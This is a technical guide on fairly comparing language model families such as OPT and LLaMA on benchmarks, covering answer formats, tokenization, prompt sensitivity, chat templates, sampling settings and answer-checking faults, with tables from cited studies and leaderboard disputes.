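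- The original code, by the benchmark's creators at Berkeley, compares the probabilities of the four letters. The model gets the mark if the right letter beats the other three, even if it would rather have continued with some other word.
- HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, takes the most probable next token from the whole vocabulary. The model gets the mark only if that token is the right letter.
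- The January 2023 version of lm-eval listed the options and compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and its text. (Biderman and colleagues describe their older versions as scoring the text without the letter.)

The prompts also differed a little. HELM and lm-eval put "Question:" before the question. lm-eval also added "Choices:" and left out the line naming the subject. All three used five worked examples. Hugging Face ran eight models through each program and got these results, in percent.

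| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points in the original code but trails it by 3.9 in lm-eval. The 7B models also switch order, with LLaMA ahead by 9.7 points in the original code and behind by 0.8 in lm-eval. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 38 points in the original code to 19 in lm-eval, because the strongest models lose many points and the weakest gain some.

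HELM and the original code give similar scores, which suggests that five worked examples were enough to get most of these models to answer with a letter. But Falcon-7B scores 2.4 points higher in HELM. HELM's stricter rule cannot cause that, because if the right letter is the most probable token overall, it is also more probable than the other three letters. So the small differences in the prompts, or in the exact token each program treated as the letter, must have changed its score by a couple of points.

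The lm-eval maintainers changed their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face reran the leaderboard. The scores used earlier in this comparison are from after the change, since LLaMA-65B's score is 63.9%.

Both letter methods drew criticism. Hugging Face worried that choosing among only four letters helps weak models too much. One reader commenting on Hugging Face (2023) called it bizarre to expect the first generated token to be the choice, given how conversational most models are. Stanford's team still kept generated letters for its later leaderboard, because many commercial services no longer provide token probabilities. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang report that the leaderboard's scores for open-weight models are within 1.8 points of the developers' own figures, except for Mistral-7B, which scored 3.5 points lower than Mistral had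 reported. MMLU scores are therefore fairly reproducible when evaluators ask for a letter in much the same way.

### Letters against answer text

The MMLU dispute involved several changes at once. Biderman and colleagues isolated the effect of format by running five base models on the same questions, with no worked examples and with raw log-likelihoods. They compared answer text with letters on ARC-Challenge, and the hybrid method with letters on MMLU.

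| Model | ARC-Challenge, answer text | ARC-Challenge, letters | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B leads Llama-2-7B by 6.6 points when models are scored on the answer text and by 29.6 when they are scored on the answer letter. Llama-2-7B's lead over Falcon-7B grows from 3.3 points to 16.9. Both formats rank the models in the same order here, except for the bottom two, but the size of the gaps depends largely on the format.

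GPT-NeoX-20B is the extreme case, scoring 72.4% on ARC-Easy by answer text and 26.5% by letters. Biderman and colleagues read its completions and concluded that it was failing to follow the lettered format. They note that if letters had been the standard from the start, researchers might have blamed the model's training data, the Pile, and wasted a lot of staff and computing time on the wrong problem.

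### Does OPT lack the knowledge or the format?

OPT's training data also came partly from the Pile. On the leaderboard, OPT-6.7B and OPT-66B both score close to chance on MMLU but well above it on ARC-Challenge. The leaderboard scored ARC-Challenge by answer text and, after the correction, MMLU by answer letter, so the two benchmarks' scores in the same table came from different formats.

Results from Gu and colleagues for other base models, with five worked examples, make a format failure look likely.

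| Model | ARC-Challenge, answer text | ARC-Challenge, letters | MMLU, answer text | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 44.6 | 26.6 | 37.7 | 25.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 49.7 | 27.2 | 42.1 | 28.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 46.4 | 27.2 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 51.2 | 66.9 | 42.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 54.2 | 52.6 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.1 | 79.3 | 51.1 | 66.6 |

OLMo-7B and OLMo-7B-0424 are successive versions of one model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their MMLU scores differ by 2 points when scored by answer text, but by 26 points when scored by answer letter. The newer version is probably a little more knowledgeable, but mostly it has learned to use the lettered format. Gu and colleagues found that the newer version's checkpoints had letter scores at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while their answer-text scores were already rising. OPT's training stopped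 at 300 billion tokens. However, 400 billion is not a general threshold, since the original OLMo-7B finished its training without learning the format.

Models with similar ARC-Challenge scores allow a rough estimate of OPT's knowledge. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Pythia-6.7B gets 39.5% on ARC-Challenge under the leaderboard's per-character rule, about the same as OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B, and 37.7% on MMLU when scored by answer text. Llama-2-13B gets 57.1% on ARC-Challenge, close to LLaMA-13B's 56.1%, and 47.6% on MMLU by answer text. If OPT-13B and LLaMA-13B follow the same pattern, the gap between them on MMLU would be about 10 points by answer text, compared with 23 by answer letter. This is only a guess, because the leaderboard prompts had 25 worked examples for ARC and Gu and colleagues used five.

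On this evidence, OPT has less knowledge than LLaMA, but its MMLU score is a poor measure of the gap. Scoring OPT on MMLU by answer text would mostly settle how large the gap is. It would also help to check which letters OPT picks, because if it answers "A" to nearly everything, its answers don't depend on the options.

### Where the prompt ends and the answer begins

The lm-eval harness attaches the space after "Answer:" to the answer to avoid an unnatural token split. For option letters, the placement of the space also determines which token the evaluator looks up. Llama 3.1's tokenizer, for example, has different tokens for "D" and " D".

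*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on MMLU, first with the space before the answer letter placed at the end of the prompt, then with it joined to the letter. Every model scored higher with the joined version, by between 0.1 and 2.5 points, and the leader changed. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct led Qwen-2.5-72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with bare letters but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with joined ones. On HellaSwag, the joined version raised Qwen-2.5-72B's score by more than 11 points. Including worked examples in the prompt did not remove the effect.

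Tokenizing the prompt and the answer separately can also cause errors, because the log-likelihood calculation assumes that the two token lists, joined end to end, match the tokenization of the whole text. Biderman and colleagues warn that most tokenizers do not guarantee this. If the prompt ends with a space, separate tokenization gives a lone space followed by "D" instead of the single token " D". An answer encoded on its own also stands at the start of a string, where many tokenizers use a different token for the same letter. The safest check is to encode the whole text as well, compare the result with the joined lists, and inspect any question where they differ.

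An early version of lm-eval had a fault of this kind that lowered the scores of LLaMA models in particular. In *Score gap in arc challenge*, the developer wonhosong reported that a LLaMA-30B derivative scored 58.3% on the leaderboard's ARC-Challenge but 65.2% with newer code. Another user reported gaps of 6 to 7 points for two more LLaMA derivatives. Leaderboard staff replied that the old code had handicapped LLaMA models because they handle whitespace differently, and their own rerun gave 64.9%.

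The fault's effect on the disputed MMLU scores is harder to measure. In the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user put the average gain from newer code at about 5 points and blamed tokenization. But LLaMA-65B gained about 15 points, and the maintainers had merged two fixes. The switch from full answers to letters probably accounts for most of LLaMA-65B's gain. The ARC-Challenge cases are clearer evidence of the fault's effect, because the change to the MMLU code should not have affected them. A 6-point loss on ARC-Challenge would have put LLaMA-7B (50.9%) behind OPT-66B (46.3%).

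### The OLMES standard

By 2024, published scores on ARC-Challenge had become almost impossible to compare. Llama-3-8B scored 60.2% on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's model card, both labeled "25-shot". Meta had scored the answer letters, while the leaderboard had scored the answer text. Llama-3-8B looked level with Llama-2-13B on the leaderboard but 11 points ahead in Meta's figures.

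Gu and colleagues wrote OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, to standardize these choices for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They specify the exact prompts, five hand-picked worked examples per benchmark and a limit of 2,048 tokens. They sample 1,000 questions from any test with more than 1,500, except MMLU, where they use all 14,042. For answer-text scoring, they subtract the prior on ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, use raw scores on BoolQ and WinoGrande, and use per-character scores on the other five, including MMLU. They run every model in both formats on each benchmark and keep the higher score.

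Some of these choices are debatable. For MMLU, Gu and colleagues average the 57 subject scores, whereas Biderman and colleagues consider it correct to average over all the questions, as the benchmark's own code does. The two averages differ by at most 1.6 points in Gu and colleagues' table. The standard seems robust to small changes. Altering the punctuation, the wording or three of the five examples changed the average score for five models on three benchmarks by at most 1.4 points.

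The Allen Institute still uses the standard, which has grown into a software framework of the same name. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the institute's OLMo 2 models, uses the same ten tasks and takes the higher-scoring of the two formats.

Two papers from 2026 criticise how OLMES handles the format. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) object that keeping the better score shows the gap between formats but doesn't explain it. They tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Mistral families with no worked examples, and found that the better format depends mostly on the benchmark. Letters gave higher scores on ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, by 24 to 36 points on average. Answer text gave higher scores on HellaSwag (by 36 points), PIQA (18) and WinoGrande (8), where the task is to continue a piece of text, much as in training. Adding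 up to ten worked examples narrowed these gaps but didn't close them.

Lee and colleagues propose a small classifier that picks a format for each question, which raised accuracy. It looks unsuitable for comparing model families. Its inputs include the index of the answer, and if that means the correct answer, the choice of format depends on information the model under test does not have.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, object that Gu and colleagues chose their settings by convention and by which gave the highest accuracy, though a setting that produces high scores may not rank models reliably. They tested whether scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance, and rank models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. On 26 models of 2 billion parameters, answer-text scoring won 76% of its paired comparisons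 with other formats on these criteria, and answer-letter scoring won 20%. On three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. They also found that using five worked examples was better than using none, and that using several prompts was better than using one.

Most strikingly, Qian and colleagues found that two defensible setups ranked six Norwegian models, which differ only in training data, in largely opposite orders (a rank correlation of −0.6). The setups differed in format, length correction, metric and the way of averaging tasks, so the reversal can't be attributed to the format alone. They also acknowledge that their criteria measure how informative a score is during training, not its validity, and that three larger models are too few to be conclusive.

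### One format for all, or each model's better one

The argument for scoring each model in its better format is that a comparison of knowledge should not penalize a model for failing to use letters. If only letters counted, OPT, Pythia and Falcon-7B would all score near 25% on MMLU, and the benchmark could not be used to rank them. Scoring only by answer text would instead shrink the differences between strong models. Llama-3-70B, for example, gets 93.7% on ARC-Challenge by letters but only 69.0% by answer text.

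The better score can come from a different test for each model. In Gu and colleagues' results for ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-7B scores higher by answer text (54.2%) and Llama-2-13B by letters (67.3%). The official gap is therefore 13 points, compared with 2 by answer text alone and 15 by letters alone. Part of the official gap reflects the larger model's skill with lettered questions, which the reader may or may not want to measure.

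Taking the higher of two noisy scores also inflates the result slightly. On a 1,000-question test, the inflation is at most about 0.9 points for a model that is equally good at both formats. It is smaller for a model that is much better at one format, because that format gives the higher score every time. The inflation matters only when the models being compared have close scores.

Choosing one format for each benchmark, as Lee and colleagues' results suggest, is a reasonable compromise for newer families, but it would not work for OPT, which would still score at chance on MMLU. The better format for a benchmark can also change. Lee and colleagues found a large advantage for answer text on HellaSwag, but Gu and colleagues got their best score there for Qwen-2.5-72B, 97.5%, with letters.

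The most informative way to compare OPT with LLaMA is to score both models in both formats and report all four results. The main comparison should use answer text, with the same length correction for both models, because only that format measures OPT's knowledge. The letter scores then show separately how much better LLaMA is at exam-style questions, which matters to anyone who wants to use it for them. Two recent families can reasonably be compared by letter on ARC and MMLU if an answer-text run has first shown that neither fails at the letter format. An instruction-tuned model may not suit either kind of scoring. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, scores base models by answer text per byte but has instruction-tuned models write out their answers, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

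## Choosing the prompt

After settling the answer format and scoring rule, the evaluator has to choose the prompt's instruction, labels (such as "Question:"), spacing and any worked examples. Giving OPT and LLaMA the same prompt may still favor one family, especially if that family's developer wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues risked favouring GPT-3 when they tested OPT on 16 tasks with the prompts OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Without worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the tasks. It did worse on MultiRC and better on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They left both tasks out of their averages because each seemed to favour one family systematically. The prompts may have suited GPT-3 better on MultiRC, but Zhang and colleagues also could not reproduce GPT-3's MultiRC score, so unreported details of OpenAI's method are at least as likely a cause.

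Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *State of What Art?* that the LLaMA paper does not disclose its instructions, so nobody can test OPT with the prompts behind LLaMA's published scores.

### How much the wording matters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of formatting alone. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they generated equivalent formats by changing capitalization, separators, spacing and the style of option labels, while keeping the worked examples and their order the same. Across ten random formats per task, the median gap between a model's best and worst accuracy was 7.5 points. The largest gap was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B.

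Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When Llama-2-7B or Falcon-7B led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. In 47% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. Adding more questions would only have made the two contradictory results look more certain.

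Mizrahi and colleagues varied the instruction instead. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions of 25 tasks, checked the paraphrases by hand, and ran up to 16 instruction-tuned models on 100 questions with each paraphrase. On 15 tasks, they found two valid paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Each of these pairs was the worst of thousands, so the result overstates the disagreement an evaluator would usually see. Still, the rankings agreed strongly across all paraphrases on only two of the 25 tasks.

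Newer models have the same problem. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on standard benchmarks and on versions with small changes that kept the meaning. A single change altered the ranking of the six models in 63% of cases. This includes swaps between closely matched models, so it does not mean that 63% of conclusions were wrong. Without worked examples, the rank correlation between the original and changed prompts was 0.63 to 0.67 after adding quotation marks or newlines, and 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation.

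The table shows how many points four of the models lost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Extra characters around the prompt | Typos and word spacing | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Evaluators often add a stray newline or quotation mark to a prompt, though they seldom add typos. That kind of change lowered the 8B Llama model's score by five points more than it lowered the 8B Qwen model's.

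Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute prompt sensitivity more to the scoring than to the models. They gave four instruction-tuned open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same questions in 12 templates. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, and the average rank correlation between templates was 0.30. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged written answers instead, the correlation rose to 0.92. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

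Rigid scoring therefore explains much of the instability, but not all of it. When human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, correctness still depended on the template for 27% of the questions. The remedy is also hard to apply to OPT and LLaMA, because base models often continue the text instead of answering. The judge needs its own prompt too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording that prompt changed the rank positions of four models in 43.3% of comparisons on SQuAD v2, a question-answering test, but never changed the rankings on a dialogue test.

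### One shared prompt, several, or one tuned for each model

Using one prompt for every model takes little work, and nobody can favour a model by putting more effort into its prompt. Hugging Face started its leaderboard for this reason. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, its team could not reproduce published scores, most of which relied on prompts or settings chosen to favour the model. However, the top-ranked model can then depend on an arbitrary choice of format. Developers can also fit models to a fixed public prompt. Biderman and colleagues report that some were fine-tuned to match the leaderboard's format, including its separators.

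Some models can't use a shared prompt as written. Mai and Liang planned one MMLU prompt for every model, but Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

Running several shared prompts shows whether one model's lead holds when the wording changes. Romanou and colleagues' runs took 5 to 15 minutes each on one high-end GPU. At that speed, testing two models with ten prompts on five benchmarks would take about 8 to 25 GPU-hours. The average score still depends on which prompts are included, since ten variants of one developer's template would share its bias.

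The results are easier to read prompt by prompt. Suppose OPT scores 35%, 40% and 44% on three prompts and LLaMA scores 43%, 49% and 50%. The two ranges overlap, but LLaMA leads on every prompt, by 8, 9 and 6 points.

The purpose of the comparison determines how to summarise a model's scores across prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best prompt's score for someone building one application, since it will use a single wording, and the average for developers describing a new model. The two measures can give different results. On a set of simple word puzzles, instruction-tuned models built on LLaMA scored about as well as those built on Google's older T5 when each used its best prompt, but worse on average because they failed almost completely on many paraphrases of the prompt.

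Tuning a prompt for each model shows what each can do when used well. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) did this for six models on seven benchmarks, with software that searched for instructions and worked examples using only training questions. With each model's best prompt, accuracy rose by 6 points on average and rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B's average lead over Qwen3 4B, a model about one-eighteenth its size, shrank from 9.4 points to 3.8. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 20-point lead disappeared, with the two models at 68.5% and 68.6%.

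Asking the models to reason step by step, which needs no tuning, raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%. The automatic search then added only 0.1 points, so a shared instruction to reason would have captured nearly all of the improvement. Aali and colleagues appear to have picked each model's best method by its test scores, which inflates the gains slightly.

Tuning a prompt can also lower a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, one search method produced a prompt that reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5%. The software had only 35 validation questions, so it probably chose a prompt that did well on them by chance. Chance matters more as the number of candidate prompts grows. If a model's true accuracy were 50% with every prompt and its results varied independently, the best of 200 prompts on a 100-question test would score about 64%. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language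 Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the test budget was small. It recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which penalises prompts whose scores are uncertain. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on new questions.

Tuning the prompt for only some of the models is worse than not tuning it for any. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows this with six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. The model bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompt and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first if it used its best prompt and the others used their worst.

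When comparing OPT and LLaMA, it is best to base the main result on several prompts given to both models. Results from prompts tuned for each model are a useful supplement if both models get the same number of candidate prompts and the same validation questions.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Base models need worked examples more than instruction-tuned models do. *Lecture 12* of the RLHF Book explains that evaluators put examples in the prompt because base models can't handle a question on its own. The examples show the task and the expected answer format.

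The number of examples in the prompt can change which model scores highest. Touvron and colleagues report these scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the models answer from memory.

| Model | No examples | 1 example | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.1 | 23.4 | 31.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.9 | 28.3 | 36.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 23.8 | 31.0 | 39.9 |

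LLaMA-13B leads GPT-3 by 5.5 points with no examples in the prompt and by only 0.4 with one. GPT-3's scores come from another paper, so different methods may explain some of that change. This is less of a concern when comparing the two largest LLaMA models. The 65B model trails the 33B model by 1.1 points with no examples and leads it by 3.9 with 64.

Including even one example in the prompt makes scores steadier. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that models are substantially less sensitive to the prompt with one example than with none. Romanou and colleagues also found that rankings were more stable with examples, although even the mildest changes still altered the order on about half of the tasks.

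The prompt's effect on model rankings differs between benchmarks. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding worked examples with written reasoning changed the ranking more on mathematics than on ARC-Challenge.

The choice and order of examples matter too, which is why Sclar and colleagues held both fixed. Evaluators should draw examples from the training questions, give both models the same ones in the same order, and repeat the test with at least one other set and one other order. The prompt also has to fit in both models' context windows. LLaMA's probably holds less text, so software that drops examples without warning to fit the window could give LLaMA fewer.

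### Chat templates

Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations in which special markers show where each message starts and ends and who is speaking. The chat template is the rule for adding those markers. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows that templates differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts a pair of instruction tags around the user's message, while Zephyr-7B's uses a marker naming each speaker. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) warns that using the wrong format usually causes a severe drop in performance but no error message.

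Even the right template can be applied incorrectly. In *why prompt templates matter*, Raschka describes software that formats the conversation as text and then tokenizes it in a separate step, which can add a second start marker. The decoded prompt looks almost identical, so it is safer to inspect the tokens.

A correct template can lower scores. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that it reduced accuracy on all six models tested, usually by a lot, and leaves it out of the main experiments.

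When a template lowers a model's accuracy, the cause may be another setting, such as the limit on answer length. In *The Powerless Noise* (2026), Llama 2 answered questions with up to 14 documents in the prompt, and the template lowered its accuracy substantially. But the length limit cut off more than half of its wrong answers, often after an opening such as "Here is the answer". Llama 3 scored 78% to 81% with the template and a higher limit.

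Worked examples complicate the template further. According to EleutherAI's *chat templates*, lm-eval can present each example as an earlier exchange, with the question as a user message and the answer as the model's reply, or put all the examples into one message. The two prompts contain the same words but different markers.

In *I can't replicate results*, a dispute on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Pretergeek reported that a model based on OpenChat-3.5 had scored about half as much there as the original. Pretergeek's own runs on three of the benchmarks gave nearly the same scores for both models. The leaderboard's staff replied that Pretergeek had applied the chat template without presenting the prompt's examples as separate exchanges, and should use both settings or neither.

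Pretergeek tried to rerun the tests with the leaderboard's version of the software, but it crashed, and the thread ends there. The settings may not be the whole explanation, because Pretergeek's commands had reproduced the leaderboard's scores for the original model. In a similar complaint, *State of Open LLM Leaderboard v2 evals and Reproduciblity Issues*, pankajmathur asked the leaderboard to rerun a model without the template.

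### Base models beside instruction-tuned ones

Instruction tuning can change a comparison more than the choice of prompt does. The LLaMA paper lists these MMLU scores, with five worked examples.

| Family and size | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30B | 26.1 | 43.2 (OPT-IML-Max) | 17.1 |
| LLaMA, 65B | 63.4 | 68.9 (LLaMA-I) | 5.5 |

LLaMA leads OPT by 37 points when both are base models and by 26 when both are tuned. Comparing base LLaMA with tuned OPT would give a lead of 20 points, and comparing tuned LLaMA with base OPT would give 43. The models differ in size, and Touvron and colleagues copied the OPT scores, so none of these gaps measures the difference between the families well.

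OPT's larger gain probably came mostly from learning the lettered format during instruction tuning, rather than from new knowledge. Its base model had probably failed to follow that format, whereas LLaMA-65B could already use the letters and so had less to gain. OPT's tuned score of 43.2% is also plausible given that a Pythia model with about 7 billion parameters and similar training data gets 38% when scored by answer text.

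Researchers disagree about whether to use the chat template when a comparison mixes base and tuned models. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends leaving it out, so that both kinds of model continue a text. Doing so improved predictions of which models are related by 1 to 3 points, but this is little evidence of how well the models answer questions. Leaving out the template may also handicap a model trained with one.

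*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) tests base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with a plain prompt, then repeats the test with the chat template. In both runs, the tuned model came out ahead of its base model at every size, but the template greatly increased the measured margins for the tuned 3B and 7B models. Reporting both runs shows which conclusions depend on the template.

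### A procedure and what to publish

1. Choose models of the same kind, base or instruction-tuned.
2. Before running either model, collect five to ten prompts from different sources, including lm-eval's default. Biderman and colleagues choose their defaults mainly by following agreed practice among model developers. That helps when comparing with published scores, but it may favour newer families.
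3. Choose the worked examples, give both models the same ones, and check that the longest prompt fits both context windows.
4. Print the tokens of one full prompt for each model. Look for a missing or duplicated start marker and, for instruction-tuned models, check that the template is the model's own.
5. Run every prompt on both models and read a sample of the answers, especially where a score is near chance.
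6. Subtract one model's score from the other's for each prompt. Report the average difference, the smallest and largest, and how many prompts each model won.
7. If tuning prompts for each model, use the same search method and budget for both, and run each final prompt once on new questions.

The write-up should state how much effort went into writing each model's prompts and list the test settings. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) has a good settings table to follow. For each benchmark, it gives the number of worked examples, whether the prompt is plain or uses a chat template, how the model generates its answer, and the metric. For example, MMLU uses five worked examples and a plain prompt, while IFEval, a test of following instructions, uses a chat template and no worked examples.

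A short note beside the scores could read as follows (the results are invented):

OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B are base models and received plain text without a chat template. Both answered the same ARC-Challenge questions with the same ten prompts and five worked examples, in the same order. The evaluators collected the prompts before running either model and did not tune them. The score is accuracy, counting the answer text with the highest log-likelihood per byte as the model's choice. LLaMA-7B scored higher on all ten prompts, by 6.1 to 13.8 points and by 10.2 on average. The prompts, software versions, token lists and individual answers are in the accompanying files.

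## Running the models and marking written answers

Log-likelihood scoring works when an evaluator can list the possible answers. Many current tests require a model to solve a mathematics problem, write a program or use software tools, which have too many acceptable answers to list. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, need to generate text even on multiple-choice questions. In these cases the model writes its answer and a program marks it. The generation settings and the marking rule can change a score by more than the gap between two families' scores.

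### Generation settings

Temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. If zᵢ is the network's raw output for token i, the software picks that token with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they have 94% and 6%, and at 0 the software always picks the first. Many evaluators also set top-p. A top-p of 0.95 keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%.

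Using one temperature for every model can favor some of them, because developers recommend different ones. Qwen3's recommended temperature for reasoning is 0.6, while Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, uses 1.0. After users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, the company traced many of them to wrong sampling settings, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. For newer families, each developer's recommended values are the safer choice. For OPT and LLaMA, a temperature of 0 is simple and removes most of the randomness.

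The length limit is the most tokens a model may write. If the model reaches the limit before giving its answer, the marker usually counts the question as wrong. In OPT and LLaMA, the prompt and the answer share a window of 2,048 tokens, so a limit of 512 leaves 1,536 for the question and worked examples. LLaMA also has less room for arithmetic because it uses a separate token for each digit.

The stopping rule matters most for base models. After answering, a base model often writes another question and answers that too, so evaluators set the software to stop generating text at a string such as "Question:". A bad choice of string can cut off the answer. The version of lm-eval behind the first Open LLM Leaderboard also stopped at any colon on GSM8K. ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, reported that Llama 3 models often wrote a colon partway through their working.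 Removing the colon as a stop string raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 85.8% to 90.9% and a fine-tuned version called Smaug from 67.8% to 88.9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 18 points to 2.

Leaderboard staff replied that they had frozen the software so that every model ran under the same setup, which would help a model on some tasks and hurt it on others. But the shared setup hurt some families far more than others. Hugging Face later found that it had caused several models, mostly from 01.AI, to score 0 on GSM8K, though they did decently on harder mathematics.

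Evaluators also choose how many answers to sample per question and how to combine them. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has only 30 problems a year, so evaluators often average 32 runs. The average is the right figure for comparing models. A model that solves a problem half the time averages 50% on it, but has a 97% chance of getting credit if one success in five attempts is enough.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four libraries present GPQA-Diamond, the 198-question version of GPQA.

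| Library | Default temperature | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | System message (text placed before the question) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-eval | 0.0 | yes | none |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | yes | depends on the model |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | 1.0 | no | none |
| Groq's openbench | 0.5 | no | "You are a helpful assistant." |

Epoch AI then varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model from August 2025. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. Epoch saw as much variation between runs of a single implementation, so it could not attribute the range to the settings. In a separate comparison, it found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to its independent ones. So on a simple test with a modern reasoning model, the choice of library seems to matter little.

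The evaluator's setup matters more in tests where a model acts as an agent, because the evaluator also chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Epoch reports that changing the scaffold moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15%. Using a standard scaffold for both models is better for comparing them, though a scaffold tuned to one model may show more of what that model can do.

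### Finding and checking the answer

*What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* (invalid-access, July 2024) pointed out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored 2.72% on the hard mathematics test in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The test has 1,324 competition problems, and each prompt contained five worked examples. The score was implausibly low for one of the strongest open models of the time.

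The model's low score came mainly from the marking. The checker accepted an answer only if it came with a set phrase that began "Final Answer: The final answer is" and ended "I hope it is correct", as staff explained in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* when ChuckMcSneed asked about another low score. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, staff told SandInTheDunes that the tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models gave good answers in a different format, which the checker marked wrong. The code that read the answers also had a fault. Staff later told MaziyarPanahi, in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, that they had found it with Meta's help and re-marked the same text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then scored 31%, which was probably still too low because the set phrase was still required.

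Staff defended the phrase by arguing that users need models to copy a format from examples. That is a real skill, and a model can fairly be criticised for lacking it. But the column was labelled as mathematics, and a reader who saw Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct far below its base model would have concluded that instruction tuning had badly damaged its mathematical ability.

Rerunning a test does not expose a fault in the checker. In *phi-3-small-128k MATH Lvl 5 is 0*, huu-ontocord questioned a Microsoft model's score of zero. Staff reran the evaluation with the same checker, got the same number and closed the discussion. Only reading the answers could have shown whether the zero was correct.

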